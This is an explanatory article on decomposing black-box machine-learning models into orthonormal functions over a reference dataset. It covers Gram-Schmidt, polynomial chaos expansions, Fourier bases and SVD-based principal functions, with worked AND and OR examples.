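# Decomposing a black-box model into orthonormal components from a reference dataset

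## What does it mean to decompose a model into orthonormal functions?

Decomposing a model into orthonormal functions means writing its output as a weighted sum of functions that don't overlap and that each have size one. Overlap and size are both computed from averages over a set of example inputs, the reference dataset. A Fourier series similarly expresses a sound wave as a sum of pure tones, but its averages are taken over time instead of over example inputs. An analyst can compute the decomposition from the model's outputs alone, so it suits models whose inner workings are inaccessible.

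Statisticians, information theorists and machine-learning researchers have developed several ways to decompose a model into orthonormal functions, but there is no single standard method. The versions share most of their mathematics and differ in which functions they add together.

### What the analyst can observe

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, used "black box" for any system whose internal logic is hidden from its user. Later definitions are based on access. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a work on outside assessment of AI companies, describes black-box access as the ability to query a model through an external interface and see its outputs, but not its weights, activations or intermediate computations. According to the glossary, most current third-party evaluations have only this access. A black-box model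 is therefore one whose outputs an analyst can observe for given inputs, but whose weights and internal activity stay hidden.

The reference dataset needs no labels, because the decomposition describes the model's outputs, not whether they are correct. The dataset also doesn't have to be the training set. *Correlated Embeddings of Pairs of Dependent Random Variables* (Hsu, Salamatian and Calmon, 2018) decomposes classifiers using new unlabelled inputs and the probabilities that each classifier assigns to the labels.

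"Black box" still covers quite different situations. In the most restricted one, the analyst has only a file of stored input-output pairs and cannot run the model. In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) had predictions from COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, but not the algorithm itself. They compared eight methods for scoring the importance of input features, and only their own could run on such a file. An analyst may also be left with only stored pairs from a model that could once be queried. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn that providers update models silently, after which outsiders cannot reproduce the earlier behaviour.

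An analyst who can run the model only on the reference inputs is slightly better off than one who has only a file of stored outputs. If the model is deterministic, running it produces the same table of numbers that a stored file would hold. In practice, though, the analyst can request probabilities where a file might record only the final label, and can repeat a query to check whether the output varies between runs.

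Allowing queries on newly made inputs is a larger step. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (Brown, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) includes them in its definition, which lets an analyst observe the output for any input. A standard example from learning theory shows how much this can add. Suppose that each input has many features, each valued -1 or +1, and that the output is the product of a few of them, with occasional random errors. Identifying those few features from random examples appears to take an amount of computation that grows steeply with how many there are. *Finding Skewed Subcubes Under a Distribution* (2019) points out that the task becomes trivial if the analyst can choose the inputs, because they can flip one feature, see whether the output flips, and repeat often enough to average out the errors.

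Inputs made by mixing features from different records may not describe anything real. Mase and colleagues give the examples of a person who finished high school before being born and a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic. Such inputs lie far from anything in the model's training data, and the model's outputs for them may be meaningless. A decomposition that relies on these outputs also no longer uses only the reference data. The mathematics below requires only one output per reference input, which can be read from a file or computed by running the model.

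### Inner product, coefficient and residual

Call the reference inputs z₁, …, zₙ. The empirical inner product of two functions g and h is the average of their product over those inputs:

⟨g, h⟩ = [g(z₁)h(z₁) + … + g(zₙ)h(zₙ)] / n

Tinati and Tu (2026) set out the properties of the inner product on functions in an appendix to *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*. Each function can be pictured as a column of its values on the n reference inputs. The inner product of two functions is then the dot product of their columns divided by n, so lengths and right angles work as they do for ordinary vectors. A function's squared length is its inner product with itself, which is the average of its squared values on those inputs.

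Functions φ₁, …, φₖ are orthonormal when every pair has inner product zero and each function's square averages one. Orthogonal is almost the same as uncorrelated, but correlation subtracts the averages first. For example, if every reference input belongs to exactly one of two groups, the two functions that mark group membership have a product of zero everywhere, so they are orthogonal, but their correlation is -1. If the set includes the constant function 1, every other function must average zero, so orthogonal functions in the set are also uncorrelated.

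Given such a set, the projection of the model f is the weighted sum of the φ's that comes closest to f, with closeness measured by the average squared difference over the reference dataset. This is ordinary least-squares regression with the model's outputs as the target. The remainder is the residual, r. Tinati and Tu prove that the residual is orthogonal to every φ and to every combination of them. The reason is easy to see: if r still overlapped with some φ, a small change in that function's weight would reduce the error, and the sum would not have been the closest one. So

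f = c₁φ₁ + … + cₖφₖ + r

with r orthogonal to everything else on the right. Now take the inner product of both sides with φ₂, say. Every term vanishes except one, which leaves ⟨f, φ₂⟩ = c₂. The weight of an orthonormal function, its coefficient, is therefore a plain average: multiply the model's output by the function's value at each reference input and take the mean. No other function enters the calculation, and adding more functions later leaves the coefficient as it was.

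Squaring both sides and averaging gives a second result, because the cross terms all vanish too:

average of f² = c₁² + … + cₖ² + average of r²

The squared coefficients add up to the model's average squared output minus the average square of the residual. When there is no residual, this is Parseval's identity. The residual therefore measures fidelity, Guidotti and colleagues' term for how accurately a summary imitates the black box. It does not measure whether the model is right about the world.

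If one of the functions is the constant function, its coefficient is the model's mean output, and the other squared coefficients, plus the average square of any residual, add up to the variance. The share of variance explained is usually more informative than the share of the average square. For example, if a model's outputs are all close to 100, the constant alone accounts for nearly all of their average square while explaining none of their variance.

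The decomposition describes a model only on the n reference inputs. Tinati and Tu note that the empirical length is only a seminorm, because a function that is zero at every reference input has length zero even if it is large elsewhere. Two models that agree on the reference dataset therefore have identical coefficients, however much they differ on other inputs. Each function is represented by a column of n numbers, so at most n functions can be mutually perpendicular. A full set of n reproduces any model on the reference data, so a residual of zero is notable only if k is much smaller than n.

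### A worked example

For example, a model might have two features, x₁ and x₂, each equal to -1 or +1. The reference dataset contains each of the four possible combinations once, with equal weight, so the features are independent. The model computes a logical AND, outputting 1 when both features are +1 and 0 otherwise. We can use the constant 1, x₁, x₂, and the product x₁x₂ as the orthonormal functions.

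| x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| +1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| -1 | +1 | -1 | 0 |
| -1 | -1 | +1 | 0 |

Each of the four functions squares to 1 on every row, so its average square is 1. The columns for x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ each contain two plus signs and two minus signs, so each averages zero and is orthogonal to the constant. Multiplying any two of these columns gives the third, which also averages zero, so the four functions are orthonormal.

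The coefficients take one line. The model's output is zero on every row but the first, where all four functions equal +1, so each average is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1/4. Hence

AND = ¼ (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)

On the second row, for instance, this gives ¼(1 + 1 - 1 - 1) = 0, which matches the model's output. Each squared coefficient is 1/16, and the four add up to 1/4. The model's average squared output is also 1/4, because it outputs 1 on one row in four.

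The mean output is also 1/4, and the variance is 3/16, with equal contributions from x₁, x₂ and their product. Dropping the product to simplify the description leaves ¼(1 + x₁ + x₂), which gives 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and -1/4 on the four rows. Each value is off by 1/4. The simplified function retains three quarters of the average square but only two thirds of the variance.

Coding the same features as 0 and 1 shows why orthonormality is useful. Call the recoded features a and b. The best fit using the constant, a and b is -¼ + ½a + ½b, which gives the same four numbers as before. Adding the product ab changes all three weights to zero, because AND is equal to ab. With the ±1 coding, adding the product left the other coefficients at ¼. The functions 1, a, b and ab are not orthogonal, so the weight of each depends on which others are in the fit.

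The construction extends to any number of ±1 features. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) proves that the products of all subsets of the features are orthonormal when every combination of feature values is equally common, and that any function of the features can be written as a weighted sum of these products in exactly one way. For example, the majority vote of three features equals ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ - ½x₁x₂x₃. The three-way interaction accounts for a quarter of the variance, even though most people would describe the rule as simple counting. The number of products doubles with each feature and passes a billion at thirty. Equal frequency is also a strong condition. If one combination were missing from the table above, the columns would no longer average zero, and when features are correlated, the products must be modified to form an orthonormal set.

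### What is orthonormal, and in which space

Papers on model decomposition use "orthogonal" and "orthonormal" for different kinds of objects. So far, the orthonormal objects have been functions of the input, and the test for orthonormality has been an average over examples. Hsu and colleagues work in this setting, using samples to estimate an expectation over the input distribution.

The nonlinear singular value decomposition of Brown and colleagues has orthonormal directions in output space. A classifier with ten classes returns ten scores, and a direction is a list of ten weights for combining them. Whether two directions are perpendicular depends only on their weights, not on the dataset. For example, if a model's two outputs are always equal, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but they give the same function. The results about squared coefficients, Parseval's identity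 and separate computation require functions that are orthonormal over the data, so orthonormal output directions don't guarantee them.

Functional ANOVA splits a function into a constant, effects of single features and interactions. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result that these components are mutually orthogonal when the features are independent. The components are not normalised, so their sizes depend on the model. Making them orthonormal only requires dividing each one by its length. In the AND example, the component for x₁ is x₁/4, which has average square 1/16 and therefore length 1/4. Dividing by that length gives the orthonormal function x₁, with coefficient 1/4.

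When features are dependent, an interaction is orthogonal only to the effects of subsets of its own features. Ferrere and colleagues build their components from a Riesz basis, a set of functions that still represents every model in exactly one way but whose members need not be orthogonal. Parseval's identity then weakens to a pair of bounds, so the average squared output lies between two fixed multiples of the sum of squared coefficients. Both multiples equal one only when the basis is orthonormal.

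### Where the basis comes from

Nothing so far determines which orthonormal functions to use, and Hsu and colleagues remark that the space of functions over data has infinitely many bases. The choice can greatly change the description of a model. For example, another basis for the four-row table has one function per row, equal to 2 on that row and 0 on the others. These functions are also orthonormal, because no two are nonzero on the same row and each has average square 4/4 = 1. In this basis, AND has a single term with coefficient 1/2, while its expansion in feature products has four terms with equal coefficients. Both expansions are exact, and the squared coefficients sum to 1/4 in each.

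An analyst can fix a list of candidate functions in advance and make them orthonormal on the reference dataset. The analyst can instead derive the functions from the model's own outputs, which tends to concentrate the squared coefficients in a few terms, or require each component to belong to a named feature or group of features. A short expansion is not necessarily informative. For example, a single function captures AND above, but that function is the model's own output multiplied by two.

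## How is an orthonormal basis built from the reference data?

The analyst can fix the candidate functions in advance, for example the constant 1, each feature, the squares of the features and the products of pairs. These candidates are usually not orthogonal on the reference data, so a coefficient computed as a plain average would mix several effects. Orthogonalizing them requires only the reference inputs, so the same basis works for every model evaluated on those inputs.

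### Gram-Schmidt on a table of function values

Write the candidates as columns of a table, with one row per reference input. The Gram-Schmidt procedure works through the columns from left to right:

1. Take the next column.
2. For each orthonormal function already in the basis, compute its inner product with the column and subtract that multiple of the function.
3. Divide what is left by its length and add it to the basis.

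Step 2 amounts to regressing the candidate on everything before it and keeping the residual. If the residual is zero, the candidate is redundant on these inputs and the analyst drops it. For example, the square of a ±1 feature is always 1, so it duplicates the constant.

Numerical software usually gets the same result from a QR factorisation. This splits the table into a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have unit length, and an upper-triangular matrix R, which records the subtractions and divisions. Multiplying Q by √n gives columns whose average square is one. The analyst can also use R to evaluate the basis functions on inputs outside the reference dataset, though the functions may not be orthonormal there.

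*Data-Driven Sensitivity Indices for Models With Dependent Inputs* (2018) also takes the inner products over the empirical data. It uses a variant called modified Gram-Schmidt, which measures each overlap on the partly reduced column instead of the original one. The result is the same in exact arithmetic but less sensitive to rounding errors.

Rounding errors matter most when candidates are nearly identical. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9999, removing one from the other leaves a column of length 0.014, and dividing by that length magnifies any rounding error about 70 times. According to *Data-driven sparse polynomial chaos expansion for models with dependent inputs* (2021), the finished functions may then no longer be orthogonal. *Polynomial chaos expansions for dependent random variables* (2019) also reports that bases built this way are poorly conditioned, so small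 numerical errors can grow large. Recomputing all pairwise inner products at the end is an easy way to check that the functions are still orthogonal.

### The order of the candidates

Gram-Schmidt never revises an earlier column, so the order of the candidates matters when they are correlated. Suppose the reference dataset for the AND model has ten inputs in which the two features usually agree. Four inputs have both features at +1, four have both at -1, and the other two are (+1, -1) and (-1, +1). Each feature still averages zero, but the inner product of x₁ and x₂ is 0.4 + 0.4 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.6, which is also their correlation.

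Suppose the order is 1, x₁, x₂, x₁x₂. The constant and x₁ are already orthonormal. Subtracting 0.6x₁ from x₂ leaves a function with average square 1 - 0.36 = 0.64, so its length is 0.8. The product x₁x₂ averages 0.6 and overlaps only with the constant, so subtracting 0.6 makes it orthogonal to the earlier functions. Its length is then also 0.8.

| x₁ | x₂ | Weight | (x₂ - 0.6x₁)/0.8 | (x₁x₂ - 0.6)/0.8 | Model output |
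|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| +1 | -1 | 0.1 | -2 | -2 | 0 |
| -1 | +1 | 0.1 | 2 | -2 | 0 |
| -1 | -1 | 0.4 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The model outputs 1 only on the top row, so each coefficient is 0.4 times its basis function's value there. The coefficients are 0.4 for the constant, 0.4 for x₁, 0.2 for the rest of x₂ and 0.2 for the interaction. Their squares, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, add up to 0.4, the model's average squared output.

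Excluding the constant, the variance is 0.24. The component for x₁ accounts for two thirds of it and the component for the rest of x₂ for one sixth. Taking x₂ first swaps these shares. AND treats its two features identically, so the difference comes entirely from the order, with the first feature's component including everything the two have in common. The squared coefficients for x₁ and x₂ sum to 0.20 in either order. The residual of a truncated expansion doesn't depend on the order either, provided that the analyst keeps the same candidate functions, because it depends only on which functions are available.

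Polynomials in one feature are naturally ordered by degree. *A Polynomial Chaos Expansion in Dependent Random Variables* (2018) points out that polynomials in several features have no such natural order, and that different orders give different bases. An analyst can most easily defend an order based on a reason from outside the data, such as one feature preceding another in time. Methods that treat correlated features without an order produce components that are not fully orthogonal.

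### Polynomials from sample moments

Engineers have long used orthonormal polynomials to replace slow simulations with fast approximations, a method called polynomial chaos expansion, where "chaos" refers to random inputs. Norbert Wiener introduced it in 1938 for inputs with a Gaussian distribution, and later authors found the matching polynomials for other standard distributions. Real features seldom follow any of these distributions exactly. In 2012 Sergey Oladyshkin and Wolfgang Nowak introduced arbitrary polynomial chaos, which needs only the moments of the data (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on).

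Oladyshkin, Praditia and colleagues (2023), in *The Deep Arbitrary Polynomial Chaos Neural Network*, set out the construction. Let μₖ be the average of xᵏ over the reference dataset, and write the polynomial of degree d as m₀ + m₁x + … + m_d xᵈ. It has to be orthogonal to every lower power of x, which gives one equation for each k from 0 to d - 1:

m₀μₖ + m₁μₖ₊₁ + … + m_d μₖ₊d = 0

Setting the same expression to 1 for k = d fixes the scale. The analyst solves these d + 1 linear equations and divides the polynomial by √m_d so that its average square is 1. At degree 1, the result is the standardised feature, (x - mean)/standard deviation.

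For example, suppose a feature equals 0, 0, 1 and 3 on four reference inputs. Its first four moments are 1, 2.5, 7 and 20.5, and the equations for degree 2 give a multiple of x² - 3x + 0.5. On the four inputs this polynomial equals 0.5, 0.5, -1.5 and 0.5. These values average zero and are orthogonal to x - 1. Their average square is 0.75, so dividing the polynomial by √0.75 gives the degree 2 basis function. The construction stops there because a feature with three distinct values allows only three orthonormal functions, including the constant. Gram-Schmidt applied to 1, x and x² gives the same functions.

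Torre, Marelli and colleagues (2018) avoided the moment method in *Data-driven polynomial chaos expansion for machine learning regression* because estimating high-order moments accurately takes many samples. This objection applies to estimates of the wider population's moments. Moments computed from the reference dataset are exact for that dataset, although a few extreme values can dominate them.

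Arbitrary polynomial chaos handles several features by multiplying the one-feature polynomials together. This works when the features are independent, because the average of a product then equals the product of the averages, so a single zero factor makes the whole inner product zero. This argument fails when the features are correlated. On the ten inputs above, x₁ and x₂ are each valid one-feature polynomials, but their inner product is 0.6. Multiplying the model's output by 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ in turn and averaging gives 0.4 each time. The squares of these averages add up to 0.64, more than the model's average squared output of 0.4. Even features that are independent in the population are rarely exactly independent in a finite sample, so the products are usually only approximately orthonormal.

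*Polynomial Chaos Expansion for general multivariate distributions with correlated variables* (2014) restores orthonormality by running Gram-Schmidt on the joint polynomials, but the basis then depends again on the order in which the polynomials are processed.

### Averaging, regression and the number of terms

When a basis is only approximately orthonormal, averaging and least-squares regression give different coefficients, because only regression corrects for the remaining overlap. For the ten correlated inputs, regressing AND on the uncorrected functions 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ gives each a coefficient of ¼, the same exact formula as in the independent case. But the squared coefficients add up to 0.25, while the average squared output is 0.4, so the squares aren't meaningful as shares of that average.

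Ordinary least squares also needs at least as many reference inputs as functions. A polynomial basis of degree up to three has 286 functions for ten features and 176,851 for a hundred. Analysts therefore limit the degree, or the number of features in a term, and often use sparse regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. If the basis is exactly orthonormal, the penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount and removes those that reach it. This shortens the description but makes the remaining coefficients too small.

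Torre and colleagues tested sparse polynomial regression in 2018 on measured outcomes, not on a model's outputs. They tried two ways of dealing with correlated features. One ignored the correlation when building the basis, and the other transformed the features into independent variables. Ignoring the correlation usually gave better predictions, because the transformation is strongly nonlinear and makes the target harder to fit with polynomials. Their results were competitive with the machine-learning methods of earlier studies:

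| Data | Average error, polynomial expansion | Average error, earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant output, 9,568 records | 3.11 MWh | 3.22 MWh (regression trees) |
| Boston house values, 506 records | $2,483 | $2,230 (neural network) |
| Red wine ratings | 0.44 points | 0.46 points (support vector machine) |
| White wine ratings | 0.50 points | 0.45 points (support vector machine) |

Orthonormality helped with fitting in a simulation of a loaded truss, where polynomials matched to each feature's own distribution consistently outperformed polynomials designed for a uniform distribution. Still, good predictions only require the terms to add up correctly. The AND formula with four quarters is also perfectly accurate, but its squared coefficients don't reliably measure each feature's share.

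The number of terms still grew rapidly. In *Deep Polynomial Chaos Expansion*, Exenberger, Ranftl and Peharz (2026) avoid writing the terms out. They randomly divide the features into small groups, build several ordinary expansions for each group, and combine these through layers of multiplication and weighted addition. Multiplying out the layers would give an ordinary expansion with exponentially many terms, but the layered version needs far fewer weights. Exenberger et al. train these weights by gradient descent, as in a neural network, because no direct formula gives them.

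In a test with 10,000 training samples, a standard truncated expansion failed at 250 inputs and the best sparse method stopped at 750, while the deep version reached 2,000. Exenberger and colleagues also tested the deep version on two physics problems with 4,096 inputs each. Its relative squared error was 0.006 on both, against 0.003 and 0.0002 for an ordinary neural network. The error on the second problem is 30 times as large as the ordinary network's, although they describe the performance as comparable. An image-processing network did much better on both problems, with an error of about 0.00007. Training the deep version is also sensitive to the starting weights, and they discarded runs that began badly.

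The advantage of the deep expansion is that an analyst can compute Sobol indices from it, which measure how much of the output's variance comes from each input, alone or through interactions. With 100 independent inputs, this took under a second, while estimating the indices for the neural network took hours and was less accurate. The calculation is exact only for the fitted expansion, not for the system it approximates, and it requires independent inputs. The inputs in the two physics problems are correlated, so the method could only be used to predict outputs in those problems.

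### Fourier bases for discrete features

Discrete features need no limit on degree, because a feature with c possible values has exactly c orthonormal functions. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) computes them with the Stieltjes procedure, which builds each polynomial from the previous two. For an ordered feature, the functions after the constant describe a linear trend, then curvature, and so on. For an unordered feature, any numbering of the categories works, though the individual coefficients may depend on the numbering. Multiplying functions of different features gives a Fourier basis for the whole input space, which generalises the products of ±1 features.

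They use this basis to find a small set of features that nearly determines a classifier's label. The set's error is the probability that redrawing all the features outside the set changes the label of a random input. For a classifier with outputs -1 and +1, the error equals ½(1 - W), where W is the sum of the squared coefficients that involve only features in the set, including the constant. Recoding AND this way, with independent features, gives -½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂. For the set containing only x₁, W is ¼ + ¼ = ½ and the error is ¼. Counting directly gives the same error, because the label never changes when x₁ is -1 and changes half the time when x₁ is +1.

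A decomposition over twenty features with six values each would have more than 10¹⁵ coefficients, so Koriche and Bounia search for the large ones. Their algorithm chooses basis functions for the first few features and estimates the sum of the squares of all coefficients that share those choices. If the sum is small, it discards the whole group. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so only a limited number of groups can be kept at each stage. The algorithm then discards features with little influence and tries every small set of the remaining features.

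The resulting set's error is within a tolerance ε of the best possible for its size, with a probability that the user chooses. This guarantee requires independent features and a distribution that gives every combination of values a positive probability. The algorithm must also query the model on newly generated inputs, so stored outputs aren't enough.

In one experiment, a single feature sometimes decides the label alone, and otherwise the label depends on the product of several others. A greedy method, which adds the most helpful feature at each step, usually chose the lone feature and stopped. The Fourier method found the full set in all 40 runs. For small neural networks trained on nine real datasets, the Fourier method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, against 211 for the greedy method. When the greedy method missed the best set, its error was at most 0.018 higher. It also took only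 a fraction of a second, while the Fourier method could take 41 minutes.

The experiments set ε to 0.35, on a scale where the error cannot exceed 0.5, so the guarantee was weak. The results were far better than guaranteed, even with 100 times fewer samples than the theory prescribes. The assumption of independence is a more serious weakness. For a network trained on COMPAS data, the best three tests were being over 31, having more than two prior offences, and being in the under-25 age category. The assumed distribution therefore includes people who are both over 31 and under 25, which is impossible.

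*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption for features with two values. For each set of features S, it defines a function equal to the product of the ±1 features in S, divided by 2^|S| times the frequency of the values those features take. Averaging over the data weights each combination of values by its frequency, which cancels the frequency in the denominator. This leaves equal numbers of plus and minus signs, which sum to zero, so each function is orthogonal to every function that depends on only some of its features. This property is called hierarchical orthogonality. Functions of different features can still have a nonzero inner product. In the correlated AND example, the single-feature functions are still x₁ and x₂, and their inner product is 0.6.

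The coefficients therefore have to come from regression. They are unique if the data contain every combination of values, but real datasets rarely do. One-hot encoding, for example, turns a category into several yes-or-no features of which exactly one is "yes", so most combinations cannot occur. When combinations are missing, many sets of coefficients fit equally well. Ferrere and colleagues use a penalty to choose among them and acknowledge that no choice is canonical.

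They tested the method on six datasets with 13 to 233 binary features, using either single-feature effects alone or single-feature effects plus pairs. Single-feature effects alone reproduced essentially all the variance of a random forest that classifies mushrooms. On a protein dataset with 80 binary features, adding pairs still reproduced only 66% of the variance for both models tested. On another protein dataset, fidelity with single-feature effects alone was 97% for a tree model but 72% for a neural network. The tree model's higher fidelity reflects its simplicity, since it predicted less accurately than the neural network.

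### A basis that is not orthonormal over the data

Orthogonal Representation Contribution Analysis (ORCA) also expands a classifier in orthonormal polynomials, but its squared coefficients measure a different quantity. Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas (2026) designed it for support vector machines in *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels*. These classifiers score an input by its similarity to weighted training examples, as defined by a function called the kernel. ORCA requires a kernel made from polynomials that are orthonormal under a fixed distribution with independent features. The score, apart from a constant, is then exactly a finite sum of those polynomials.

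To compute each coefficient, ORCA multiplies the polynomial's value at each training example by the example's label and its weight in the trained machine, then sums the results. This requires access to the machine's internal weights, so ORCA is not a black-box method. The squared coefficients add up to the squared norm that training penalises, which equals the average squared score, without the constant, under the kernel's fixed distribution. On reference data, the polynomials generally aren't orthogonal, so the squared coefficients don't divide up the variance.

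Soto-Larrosa and colleagues trained four classifiers on different two-feature problems and built test sets on which each scored exactly 90%. Interactions accounted for 18.6%, 0.5%, 26.3% and 99.8% of the squared norm. The classifier with 18.6% was trained on labels generated by a rule with no interaction, so the figure describes the fitted classifier, not the rule. They also trained five classifiers on the same spiral-shaped data with different kernels. Accuracy was 97% or 99%, while the share of interactions ranged from 70% to 87%. Each kernel has its own distribution, so these shares differ partly because the classifiers differ and partly because the norm does.

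## Can the components be computed from the model's own outputs?

If a model has several outputs, the analyst can derive the orthonormal functions from those outputs instead of proposing polynomials or feature products. On the reference dataset, no other set of the same size reproduces the outputs more accurately. However, the functions describe patterns that the outputs share, so a model with a single output yields only one function.

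### The SVD of an output table

Arrange the outputs in a table with one row per reference input and one column per output, then subtract each column's average. The singular value decomposition (SVD) factorises this centred table as

Y = U S Vᵀ

U and V each have perpendicular columns of unit length. A column of U contains one number per reference input, and a column of V contains one number per output, so each column of V is a direction in output space. S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative weights, the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ ….

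Multiplying column j of U by √n turns it into a function φⱼ whose average square is one. If its singular value is positive, φⱼ also averages zero, because every column of the centred table does. These functions are therefore uncorrelated as well as orthogonal. Output k equals its mean plus a weighted sum of these functions, where φⱼ has weight sⱼVₖⱼ/√n. Projecting the outputs onto perpendicular directions other than those found by the SVD would usually give correlated functions.

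For example, a model with two independent ±1 features might output both AND and OR, where OR is 1 if at least one feature is +1.

| x₁ | x₂ | AND | OR | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | √2 | 1 |
| +1 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| -1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| -1 | -1 | 0 | 0 | -√2 | 1 |

The SVD gives the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, -1)/√2, so φ₁ comes from the sum of the outputs and φ₂ from their difference. φ₁ accounts for two thirds of the total variance and φ₂ for the rest. In terms of the features, φ₁ is (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which depends on how many features are +1, and φ₂ is x₁x₂, which depends on whether they agree. But the calculation uses only the output columns, and a larger model's functions may not have such simple formulas.

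To evaluate φⱼ on a new input z, the analyst obtains the model's outputs y(z), subtracts the reference means ȳ and takes the dot product with column j of V, written vⱼ:

φⱼ(z) = √n (y(z) - ȳ) · vⱼ / sⱼ

For outputs (1, 1), subtracting the means (¼, ¾) gives (¾, ¼). The dot product of this vector with (1, 1)/√2 is 1/√2, and dividing by s₁/√n = ½ gives √2, as in the top row. Evaluating the component functions at a new input requires the model's outputs for that input, whereas a polynomial basis function can be evaluated from the features alone.

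Keeping only the k largest singular values gives the smallest total squared error that any k functions can achieve (the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem). The average squared error per reference input is then the sum of the dropped sⱼ² divided by n.

The number of functions an analyst needs depends on how strongly the outputs are correlated. *Bayesian parameter estimation for relativistic heavy-ion collisions* (2018) applies the method to a simulation of atomic nuclei colliding, which has over 100 outputs. Four functions explain about 95% of the variance, and eight explain 99%. These percentages are for standardised outputs and would change if the outputs were scaled differently. If the OR output above were multiplied by 100, it would account for nearly all the variance, and φ₁ would become almost a copy of it.

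*Uncertainty quantification in urban drainage simulation* (Nagel, Rieckermann and Sudret, 2017) combines this method with the polynomials of the previous section. The paper's simulator uses eight uncertain parameters to predict the storm-water outflow from Adliswil, a Swiss town, at 601 points in time. The analysis uses about 2,000 stored runs. Outflows at neighbouring times are highly correlated, so a few functions can replace the 601 outputs. The paper fits a sparse polynomial expansion to each function. The polynomials are approximate, but they express the functions in terms of the parameters and give new predictions without another 20-second run of the simulator.

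### Principal functions of a classifier

A classifier's outputs are probabilities, so they already share a scale. But the plain SVD treats a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 the same as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51, even though the first doubles the probability of a rare label. Hsu and colleagues use a version of the SVD that accounts for how common each label is and pairs each function of the input with a function of the label.

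A function of the label is just a score for each label. For an image classifier, one such function might give +1 to every animal and -1 to every vehicle. The classifier's probabilities for an image then determine an expected score, which is close to +1 if the classifier is confident that the image shows an animal. The principal functions are pairs of input functions fᵢ(x) and label scores gᵢ(y) that satisfy two conditions:

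- **Orthonormality.** The average of fᵢfⱼ over the reference inputs is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The same holds for gᵢgⱼ, averaged over the labels with each label weighted by its mean predicted probability. The pair f₀, g₀ is the constant 1.
- **Diagonalisation.** The expected value of gᵢ given the input x is √λᵢ fᵢ(x), and the expected value of fᵢ given the label y is √λᵢ gᵢ(y).

Diagonalisation means that predicting a label score involves only its partner. The number λᵢ, called a principal inertia component, is the squared correlation between fᵢ and gᵢ when labels are drawn from the model's probabilities. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the share of the score's variance that the input accounts for. The input determines the score completely when λᵢ is 1, and the expected score is the same for every reference input when λᵢ is 0.

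The leading non-constant pair has the highest correlation possible between a function of the input and a function of the label. Each later pair has the highest correlation among functions orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The pairs also give the least-squares estimate of any other label score from the input. If the score is β₀g₀ + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …, the estimate is β₀f₀ + β₁√λ₁f₁ + β₂√λ₂f₂ + …. The estimate shrinks a part of the score more when the model's predictions link that part more weakly to the input.

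The name "principal inertia components" comes from correspondence analysis, a technique for displaying the relationship between two variables in a table of counts. *An Exploration of the Role of Principal Inertia Components in Information Theory* (2014) traces the idea to Hirschfeld, Gebelein, Sarmanov and Rényi, and defines the components as squared singular values. Hsu and colleagues formally define them the same way, but elsewhere they use the name for the unsquared correlation. A published value of 0.8 may therefore already be squared, or it may be a correlation whose square is 0.64.

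### From probabilities to principal functions

Hsu, Salamatian and Calmon (2019), in *Correspondence Analysis Using Neural Networks*, proved that the factors found by correspondence analysis are exactly the principal functions. The same SVD therefore works on a classifier's probabilities. Let p(y|zᵢ) be the probability that the classifier gives to label y for reference input zᵢ, and let p̄(y) be the average of this probability over all n inputs. The analyst then:

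1. Computes a scaled table Q, whose entry for input i and label y is [p(y|zᵢ) - p̄(y)] / √(n p̄(y)).
2. Factorises it by SVD as Q = UΣVᵀ.
3. Multiplies column j of U by √n to get the values of fⱼ on the reference inputs.
4. Divides the entries of column j of V by √p̄(y) to get the label scores gⱼ(y).
5. Squares the jth singular value to get λⱼ.

Apart from the constant √n, the only difference from the plain SVD is the division by √p̄(y), which gives more weight to changes in the probability of rare labels. A given departure from the average counts five times as much for a label with average probability 0.01 as for one with average probability 0.25.

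Diagonalisation also gives a way to evaluate fⱼ on a new input x. The analyst multiplies each predicted probability p(y|x) by gⱼ(y), adds the results and divides by √λⱼ. Every non-constant principal function with λⱼ above zero is therefore a weighted sum of the classifier's output probabilities.

The pairs together reproduce the classifier through the reconstitution formula:

p(y|x) = p̄(y) [1 + √λ₁ f₁(x)g₁(y) + √λ₂ f₂(x)g₂(y) + …]

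The formula starts from the average probability of each label, and each component raises or lowers it depending on the input. The formula is exact when all components are included. Ramos, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Expectation Operators via Functional Newton Updates*, describe the same decomposition for any pair of random variables. They show that the d largest components give the best d-component approximation to the ratio p(y|x)/p̄(y). The average squared error, with inputs and labels weighted by their own average frequencies, is the sum of the omitted λ's. The approximate probabilities for an input still add up to 1, although some may be negative.

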